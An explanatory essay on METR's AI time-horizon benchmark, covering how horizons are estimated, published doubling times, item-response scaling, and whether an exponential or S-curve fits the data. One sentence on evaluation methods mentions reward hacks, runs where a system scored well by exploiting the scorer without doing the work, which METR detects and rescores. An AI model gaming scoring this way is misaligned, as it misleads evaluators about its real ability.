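# Extrapolating AI capability trends from benchmarks: when a fitted exponential can and cannot forecast general ability

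## What is being extrapolated, and to what?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with people. Once systems from several years have been scored on the same benchmark, a forecaster can fit a curve to the results and extend it to a future date. Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually understood as a system that matches people at most intellectual work) start this way. The best-known series of results comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do without human help. METR grades systems by the length of the tasks they complete, mostly in software. That length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, doubling at roughly equal intervals.

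What a forecaster can conclude from the curve depends on the tasks as much as on the dates. For example, a driving school tests a learner every week on the same fifty exercises, which are her benchmark. Some exercises are variants of one another, such as parking behind a van and parking between two cars, so a learner who fails one will probably fail the other. A group of such variants is a task family. The school chose the fifty exercises to represent ordinary daytime trips in a quiet town, where roundabouts are common and ice is rare. Those trips, with their mix of common and rare situations, are the task distribution. But the learner wants a job delivering parcels in a big city all year round. The delivery trips are the target distribution, and the difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. If she has passed two more exercises every week since January, her instructor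 has decent grounds for predicting her score in three weeks, but much weaker grounds for predicting how she would manage in the city today.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The paper used 170 tasks from three suites:

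- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in 46 families, from cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. They take people between a minute and about 30 hours.
- RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, each of about eight hours.
- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single steps of one to 30 seconds. METR wrote them because models from before 2023 could do too little on anything longer.

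In one of the shortest tasks, the model must pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. In a nine-minute task, it must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it must write code for graphics chips to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every answer. Because results within a family of similar tasks are correlated, METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that a dozen crossword puzzles do not count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence.

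The next step is to find out how long each task takes a person. METR hires people with about five years of relevant experience on average, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current figures. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, an average suited to quantities that differ by ratios. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses expert estimates or times from its quality checks.

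These people start each task without prior knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's own code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable newcomer two hours, and someone who knows the project may need far less.

Only 286 of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks in the 2025 paper succeeded, and the average human time leaves out the failures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how this and other uncertainties in the human times affect the results. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double,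 changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is expected, because an error that stretches all the human times by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and the reanalysis could not test for one plausible cause of such an error, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

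The AI systems then attempt the tasks. METR runs each model in a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its successive actions, and now launches six independent runs per task. (*METR Time Horizons*, a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, gives about eight for the original measurements.) Software and then human reviewers look for reward hacks, runs in which the system scored well by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and METR rescores those runs where needed.

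For each model METR now has a success rate on every task and a human time for every task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language post that accompanied the paper, reports that human time strongly predicts whether a model succeeds. METR summarises the relation with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near certain success on very short tasks to near certain failure on very long ones:

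p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, h is its 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The approach comes from item response theory, a group of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together from the pattern of successes. METR simplifies it by using human time as the measure of difficulty.

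For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for the model, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Task length doubles 3.4 times between 27 and 289 minutes, while the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. So β is about 0.41, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a third. The formula then gives a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour one. It returns a number for any task length, tested or not. For a task that takes a working month (167 hours), it gives about 11%, although the original suite contained nothing longer than about 30 hours.

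A horizon quoted without its success rate leaves out much of the result, because the length depends heavily on that rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were roughly five times as long as 80% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is nearly eleven.

METR warns against two common misreadings of the horizon. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a system can run unattended; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length predicts success well across the whole suite, but something else decides most individual cases, so the mix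 of tasks near the horizon can change the estimate.

The last step yields the famous chart. METR plots each model's horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic axis, and fits a straight line:

log₂ h(d) = a + d / D

Here d is the date in months from some starting point, a is the logarithm of the horizon at that point, and D is the doubling time. Every D months the left side rises by one, so h doubles. Each point the line is fitted to is the output of a logistic fit, not a raw score, and that fit depends on estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

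### The series and its doubling times

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) repeats most of the series in round numbers. The newest model for which METR has published a horizon on its older suites is Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Source of the figure |
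|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours | Faster, Please! |

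The figures come from two sets of tasks. Those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are from METR's original suite, which METR replaced in January 2026 with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). GPT-5's estimate rose with the new suite, from 2 hours 17 minutes to the three hours in the table. METR (2026) attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and adds that the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, and these did not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so any trend line that goes back to 2019 still uses the original suite for its earliest points.

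METR needed the larger suite because models were failing too few tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's (2026) progress report for February. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish them. A time horizon becomes hard to estimate well before that, because the logistic fit needs failures as well as successes. TH1.1 included more long tasks, but METR had actual human times for only 5 of the 31. By May 2026 it was marking every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, and the interval around its estimate for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours.

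METR responded to this with its update of 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate publicly available models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and development. Their new suite, TH2, includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and it has more open-ended tasks than its predecessors, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. METR also included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation, and the models did worse on these than on coding.

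Adding longer tasks of the familiar kind extends the range the suite can measure, while adding open-ended tasks changes the population of tasks that the suite samples. A doubling time from the new suite therefore comes from a different mix of tasks as well as a few more months of data.

The published doubling times differ a good deal, and most of the spread has a simple source:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Data behind it |
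|---|---|---|
| about 7 months | 3.3-fold | 13 frontier models from 2019 to early 2025, original suite |
| about 196 days | 3.6-fold | whole series since 2019, METR's table of January 2026 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | models since 2023, same table |
| 89 days | 17-fold | models since 2024, same table |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | reported for the update of November 2026 |

The 2025 paper and the January 2026 table give nearly the same doubling time over the full period. The drop from seven months to 89 days comes almost entirely from starting the fit in 2024, which excludes the slower years before it. That may be the right choice if growth sped up in 2024, but it leaves fewer models and a shorter span to fit. The 89-day figure also predates March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its statistical procedure that had affected its measurements. The doubling time reported for November, about 110 days,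 is longer than the January figure but still much shorter than the original paper's seven months.

For the most recent models, some forecasters infer a time horizon from a general score instead of measuring it on tasks. One such score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces a chart of this kind by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available systems from a similar index internal to Anthropic, not from their performance on tasks that long.

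### Later dates and other tasks

A forecaster can extrapolate METR's trend line to later dates for the same kind of task. She can also extrapolate it to other kinds of task, by claiming that a system with a given horizon on METR's suite has a related ability in legal work or AI research at the same date. The chart has an axis for dates but none for kinds of task, which is probably one reason forecasters so often extrapolate to other tasks without saying so.

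Extending the trend line requires only its slope and a starting point. Kwa and colleagues used this method in 2025 to forecast a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of 167 hours. Those doublings would take until spring 2028 at seven months each, until spring 2027 at 3.6 months each, and until January 2027 at 89 days each. These forecasts assume that whatever drove the growth will continue at the same rate, and that a month-long task differs from a day-long one only in length. Checking them will require someone to build long enough tasks.

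Extending the trend to other tasks raises different questions, which testing new models on the same suite can't answer. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, a very critical essay, quotes METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real ones: a program can score all of them, none involves other autonomous agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers goes too far, because the list shows that the tasks differ from office work but not how much the differences matter. Forecasters who extend the trend to office work still have the burden of showing that it applies there.

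Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training reinforces those that score well. This works best where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of AI capability, but cautions that all three lie mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy and AI companies have deliberately sought gains. Progress on tasks that are hard to check may not have sped up in the same way. If so, performance on METR's suite improves faster than performance on other work partly because a program can score the suite's tasks.

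Performance on the target tasks can lag behind the benchmark in two ways. The level gap is how far behind it is at a given date, measured in doublings of the time horizon. If a system handles four-hour tasks on the benchmark and half-hour tasks in a certain profession, the level gap is three doublings. The growth gap is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If there is no growth gap and the time horizon doubles every four months, the profession in this example stays a year behind the benchmark. If there is a growth gap, the delay changes over time, and a forecaster who treats it as constant will get later dates wrong.

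*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes both moves in its claim about general AI. Witkin quotes the group calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". As Naam describes the group's chart, it had AI systems completing software tasks of several months by late 2026 and of more than a year by the end of 2027, on a scale like METR's. This extends the trend forward in time, with the added assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. But a system that can finish a year-long software task with a clear specification is not yet general. In the scenario, such systems take over AI research itself, and the faster research then produces AI that surpasses people across the board. Getting from the chart to that outcome requires assuming, without evidence from the chart, that skill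 at specified, checkable programming brings with it the ability to choose research directions and recognise a good result, and later the abilities that other professions need. The group was aware of at least part of the problem, since Naam credits it with saying that benchmark times and real working times might be far apart.

Kwa and colleagues had separated the two steps in their own forecast. They wrote that if their results generalise to real software tasks, the trend predicts that within five years AI will be able to automate many software tasks that now take people a month. They extended the trend in time, stated the move to other tasks as a condition, and limited the claim to software.

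A benchmark trend that continues as predicted is weak evidence that the skill it measures carries over to real work, and vice versa. If new models land exactly on METR's line for a year, that shows the line was a good guide to METR's tasks. A study in which today's systems do well at some real job shows that the skill carries over to that job now, on tasks that take hours. A forecast of AGI needs the skill to carry over later, when the line has reached tasks that take months or years, and nobody can yet compare the benchmark with real work of that length.

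## Is the exponential a property of the AI systems or of the scale?

A benchmark score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100%. A system that solves 10% of the tasks can double its score only three times, to 80%. The exponential on METR's chart appears only after METR converts success rates into minutes of human work. People often compare the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) contrasts transistors, which are physical objects that anyone can count, with time horizons, which are statistical estimates. Estimating time horizons by a different method can give a different curve.

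The choice of unit matters a great deal too. Here are approximate results for three models on METR's original suite, with the success rate also written as odds:

| Model | Average success rate | Odds of success | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 66% | 1.9 to 1 | about 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 3 to 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, seven months before Opus 4.5. Over those months the success rate rose by nine percentage points, the odds of success rose by about half, and the time horizon tripled. Someone who saw only the success rates would probably describe the progress as steady and rather modest.

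The mix of tasks in the suite explains most of the difference. The tasks run from about one second to about 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings of length. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would cover roughly another 6% of the tasks. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled and the score rose by five points, which is close to that estimate. So a score that rises six points every four months and a horizon that doubles every four months can be two measurements of the same progress.

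This matters for forecasting because people tend to extend whichever line looks straight. A straight line through the scores of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 reaches the maximum of 100% in the first half of 2027, while one through the logarithms of their horizons passes a working week, then a month, then a year, and keeps rising without limit. The three results in the table don't favour either extrapolation.

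### Ability, difficulty and human time

METR's conversion into minutes isn't arbitrary. It builds on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. The fitted model assigns high difficulty to questions that only strong test-takers get right, and high ability to test-takers who get difficult questions right. Many versions add a slope for each question, because some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others.

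In the Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every question by about 2.7. But the scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Most readers also can't tell what a system can do from an ability of 3.2.

METR's use of human time ties difficulty to something people understand. Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring and trace the general idea back to the Lexile Framework, a scale for reading ability. (The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such anchor, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its points harder to interpret.)

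Anchoring requires a rule for converting time into difficulty. METR's rule is that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Under this rule, an ability that rises by a constant amount each month produces a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals.

There are reasons to expect the time humans need for a task to grow exponentially with its difficulty. A large task often consists of several smaller tasks, each made up of several smaller ones, so each step up in complexity multiplies the time. Psychologists also commonly model the time people take on test questions as varying by ratios, with an abler person needing a constant fraction of another's time. But if this relation holds in general, any test-taker who improves steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon. That would include a schoolchild who progresses from times tables to university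 mathematics, though few people would call her thousands of times more capable at the end.

### Some doublings are easier than others

Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's conversion rule on METR's public data, which cover 26 AI systems and 228 tasks in 79 families from the TH1.1 suite. For 29% of the tasks, an expert supplied the human time.

Their baseline is a logistic fit in which success falls off equally steeply with task length for every system. It comes from a research note by METR (2026) on how modelling choices affect time horizons, and it beat METR's usual method on 11 of the 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. They then replaced one part of it:

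log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

As in METR's formula, p is the chance of success, t is the human time and β is the steepness. The new symbols are α, the system's ability, and f, a function that converts human time into difficulty. In the baseline, f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead let it be a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which could bend but not fall. All 26 systems share one spline. METR had earlier tried fitting a separate spline to each system, which did not beat the baseline.

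Their second model is a fuller item-response model. Each task has its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than its length suggests, and tasks in the same family can deviate together. The model also gives repeated runs on the same task less weight, because their results tend to agree and so add less information than independent runs would. If runs were independent, a system would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks it attempted. The actual figure was 83%.

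A more flexible curve always fits its training data at least as well as a simpler one, so the models have to be compared on data they weren't fitted to. Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and scored its predictions on the fifth, rotating through all five. They kept each family in a single group so that the fitting data wouldn't include close variants of the test tasks. Both new models had better average scores than the baseline on all of the 12 measures, which combine four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. For most individual systems the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from pooling all 26.

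The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its length, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means the suite's 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than its 2-minute tasks.

A system's 50% horizon is the task length at which difficulty equals the system's ability. Where the spline is flat, a small gain in ability makes the horizon much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tenfold increase in human time adds two points of difficulty on the flat stretch and ten points elsewhere. A system that gains one point of ability a month would then go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one in two months, but would need another ten months to reach five hours. Both steps are tenfold, so they have the same height on METR's chart.

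The correction mainly affects systems from around the time of GPT-4. For six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the estimates change substantially, and some move outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, all three models give nearly the same estimates, so a forecaster who starts from Claude Opus 4.6 gains little from using the spline.

Recent horizons are more sensitive to other choices. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that pulls uncertain estimates towards moderate values. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five weeks of progress at the rate reported in November 2026.

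Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities from their second model without converting them into minutes. After they rescaled the abilities with two constants, the plot was almost identical to METR's, with an R² of 0.996 on the logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match was visibly closer than the one between METR's horizons and the second model's horizons. Their explanation is that each ability estimate draws on a system's results across the whole suite, so a local bend in the conversion has little effect on it. METR's chart therefore seems, in effect, to show ability on the suite, with the axis labeled in minutes.

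The exponential comes partly from the AI systems and partly from the tasks and the people timed on them. The systems' ability on these tasks has risen fairly steadily from one release to the next, while difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the time people need. If difficulty had risen in proportion to that time, the same steady gains in ability would have given a straight line in minutes.

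Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth METR observed. Release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method could not have created the upward trend. If AI progress had stalled in 2024, the chart would have shown it.

The ability scale also depends on an assumption, because the Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong systems from weak ones equally sharply. If long tasks separate them more sharply than short ones, a system that improves at a constant pace will appear to speed up as it moves from short tasks to long ones. This could explain some of the faster growth since 2024. The close match between abilities and horizons can't rule this out, because neither method lets sharpness vary between tasks.

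The conversion is least certain for long tasks, where forecasts most depend on it, because TH1.1 has few measured human times for these tasks and none of its tasks are longer than about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that the nearly straight relation may not hold for longer tasks. If the spline flattens again after 30 hours, horizons could go from a day to a month with little gain in ability. If it steepens, horizon growth would slow even if ability kept improving steadily. Kinniment and colleagues' new suite includes tasks in this range, and their paper has one appendix on estimating difficulty and another on diagnosing the time horizons.

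### What does a minute of human time measure?

Nguyen and Fithian offer five questions to ask of any benchmark that expresses capability in an outside unit such as human time:

1. Are the tasks representative enough of real ones that solving them shows the capability of interest?
2. Do one number for each system's ability and one for each task's difficulty describe the results well, or would a model with more numbers do much better?
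3. Does the outside unit have an objective meaning that stays the same from task to task and captures something relevant, and has someone measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict how difficult the tasks are for AI systems?
5. Do equal steps on the scale mean the same thing everywhere along it?

They assume favourable answers to the first three and investigate the last two. On METR's suite, human time predicts difficulty well overall but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard. (Outside software, human time sometimes predicts AI success only weakly.)

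Much of the criticism of METR's chart concerns the third question. Witkin objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widens the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. That result addresses the sample's size better than its bias, since people who are all unusually fast or slow can still give consistent times.

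Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises METR's tasks but rejects ranking their difficulty by how long people take. In one task he describes, the system must write code to match payments from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification has 3,000 words and many edge cases, and experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average. People may need that long because there are so many rules to read, implement and check. A shorter task that depends on one unusual idea could well be harder for a machine, and timing people on both tasks wouldn't reveal that.

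The 2025 essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* extends the objection beyond software. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. The author asks whether that makes Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel is hard because of the physical work, while persuading a head of state to end a war is hard for entirely different reasons. The author doubts that time is a common unit for such different kinds of difficulty.

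I think this objection is strong against a single scale for everything people do, but weaker against METR's suite, where most tasks are similar and the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty. The objection gets stronger as a benchmark includes more varied work.

A two-hour task is exactly twice as long as a one-hour task, but a system with a two-hour time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a one-hour horizon, even if both horizons are measured perfectly.

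The choice between minutes and doublings changes which steps in the series look largest. According to Lee, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, and later from about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months apart. In minutes, the second step is about a hundred times as large as the first and equal to all the progress in computing up to GPT-5.2, but in doublings it is only a third as large as the first. No experiment can show which description is right about capability in general, because nothing outside the scale determines how much capability a minute represents.

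Other scales have the same problem. A raw score counts solved tasks, and an ability estimate from item response theory describes the odds of success on a particular set of questions. The problem matters little for chess ratings, which describe the chances of winning, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. General capability has no single such outcome to use as a unit.

Some conclusions are the same on any scale. If one model has a longer time horizon than another, it also ranks higher when horizons are converted to doublings or points of ability. The date on which a system first completes half of METR's eight-hour tasks doesn't depend on the scale either. But claims that a model is twice as capable as the last one, or that AI progress in general is accelerating, do depend on it. A forecaster can say that time horizons on METR's tasks have grown exponentially without deciding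 which scale measures capability, but to say that AI capability has grown exponentially, she also needs an argument for measuring it in minutes.

### Can the scale predict without a natural unit?

A common reply is that a measure only has to predict. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* concedes that this is possible in principle and mentions Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete abstract patterns. The patterns have no obvious connection with most of what people do, yet the scores correlate with other abilities well enough to be useful. A commenter on the essay compares METR's trend with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as developers train it with more data and computing power. Theory gave no firm reason to expect lower error to go with better performance on such a wide range of other tasks, but it did.

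The reply holds up well on METR's own suite. The time humans take on a task helped predict success on task families that Nguyen and Fithian had kept out of the fit, even with the simple straight-line conversion.

It holds up less well on related work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on the company's research tasks in October was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight. Doubling the length cut the odds of success by a little over a third, much as it did for Opus 4.5 on METR's suite. But success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, a difference that would take about five doublings of length to produce at the same rate. Some of that difference may be because monitoring tasks are shorter, but the kind of work probably matters a great deal as well.

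Forecasts of general AI are much longer-range predictions that use progress on today's tasks to estimate when systems will acquire very different skills. The essay compares this to using Stone Age canoeing records to forecast the moon landing. Simple skills usually come before advanced ones, so the order is easy to guess, but we can't tell from the order how much time will pass between them.

A forecaster can at least check whether the time a task takes humans is a sensible scale for the work she has in mind, by seeing whether it separates the tasks current systems complete from those they fail. If it doesn't, another property of the tasks might measure their difficulty better. Nguyen and Fithian raise this possibility for robotics.

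## Can the data tell an exponential from a curve that will bend?

METR's time horizons have doubled at roughly regular intervals since 2019. They might go on doing so, level off, or double faster and faster, and all three futures fit nearly the same past. With h for the time horizon and d for the date in months, forecasters mostly choose between these curves:

- **Exponential:** h(d) = h₀ · 2^(d/D). The horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months without end.
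- **S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve:** h(d) = C / (1 + e^(−k(d − m))). The horizon first grows almost exponentially, at a rate set by k. At the date m, the inflection point, it stops gaining speed, and it then levels off towards a ceiling C.
- **Faster than exponential:** h(d) = h₀ · (T / (T − d))^q. Each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite at the date T. A larger q makes the acceleration gentler.

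An S-curve is hard to recognise from its first half. It falls below the exponential that extends its early part by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 1% below at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below at 10%. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, it is half as high as the exponential, or one doubling behind. METR's margins of error for a single model have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, according to a note by one of the 2025 METR paper's main authors. The gap therefore becomes as large as that margin only at the inflection point. Three doubling times later, the exponential is nine times as high as the S-curve.

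METR found that for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. It also calls an S-curve a poor fit, because growth shows no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling to almost any value. But an S-curve with a high enough ceiling can match any exponential, so it can't fit much worse. The problem is that the ceiling can't be determined from the data.

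### An S-curve that bent in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue from METR's own data that a plateau may be near. They fitted one S-curve to the time horizons of 15 models that led the field when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper, whereas METR's 2025 paper had reported one far in the future. Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible, but argue that the data support a plateau about as well.

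They also built a model that multiplies two components, a model's base ability and its reasoning, and tried three shapes for the components. They compared all the curves by their mean squared error. The last column here is the square root of that error, which gives the typical miss in minutes:

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
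| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | success on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both splines | success on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | success on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curve in the top row is the only curve fitted to the quantity used for the ranking, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also note that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. The bottom row shows how little the ranking means. The model there is a product of exponentials, which becomes a plain exponential like METR's if reasoning contributes nothing, so it could have matched METR's error. Its error is eight times as large because it was fitted to a different quantity.

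Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit. If a curve assigns GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4, the squared error is 16. If it misses GPT-5's 137 minutes by only 10%, the squared error is 188. GPT-2's horizon is a few seconds at most, so a curve can be wrong about it by a factor of ten and add almost nothing to the total error. If errors were measured in logarithms, the twofold miss on GPT-4 would count about fifty times as much as the 10% miss on GPT-5. Logarithms are the more sensible choice because the uncertainty in a horizon is a ratio. The S-curve is in effect fitted to a handful of models from 2024 and 2025, and over such a short period many curves, including the middle of an S-curve, look nearly straight in minutes.

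Later models can test the S-curve, because its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. Ge and colleagues don't report the ceiling, but models released around the inflection date give a good estimate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The curve typically misses by only five minutes, so its height at the inflection on 6 June must be around 1 hour 40 minutes, and its ceiling roughly three and a half hours.

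On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had published a higher value, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because the 95% interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes. But Opus 4.6 followed in February with 12 hours. METR measured it on the newer suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by about a third, but raising the ceiling by a third still leaves it below five hours, at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. By November, the leading systems were far above the ceiling. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week.

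So this S-curve levelled off much too early. A later plateau is still possible, since anyone can refit the curve with a higher ceiling after each new model, but a ceiling that has to be raised each time is of little use for forecasting.

### Exponential growth from a series of S-curves

The model with two components explains why a plateau might follow years of exponential growth:

h(d) = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

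Here b is base ability, which comes from training on large amounts of text and from other training that doesn't target reasoning. The function r is reasoning ability, which developers add by training a model to work through a problem step by step before answering. It is zero for models without that training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each component contributes. In the version with S-curves, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues suggest that growth from more data and larger models faded as scaling became too expensive, while reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, kept the total rising.

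This model also implies a limit. An S-curve can't double again after its inflection, so the product of the two can't quadruple after June 2026. The model's projection stays close to METR's until early July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-5 gives about seven hours. The model therefore allows less than 30 hours in total, which is shorter than a working week, unless developers find another source of progress. METR's seven-month trend also did badly over the same period, since Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February.

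Ge and colleagues then prove a more general theorem. It concerns k components that multiply one another, each following an S-curve, with inflections a constant time α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and α is at least 2

Before the first inflection, every component is growing exponentially and the product grows like e^(kx). After the last one, the product stays between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum. In between, it is approximately

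f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, roughly the number of components that haven't yet reached their inflection. Suppose there are five components, and their product doubles every 4 months at first. The doubling time rises to 5 months when the first component is exhausted, then to about 7, 10 and 20 months as the next three are exhausted, and growth stops after the last one.

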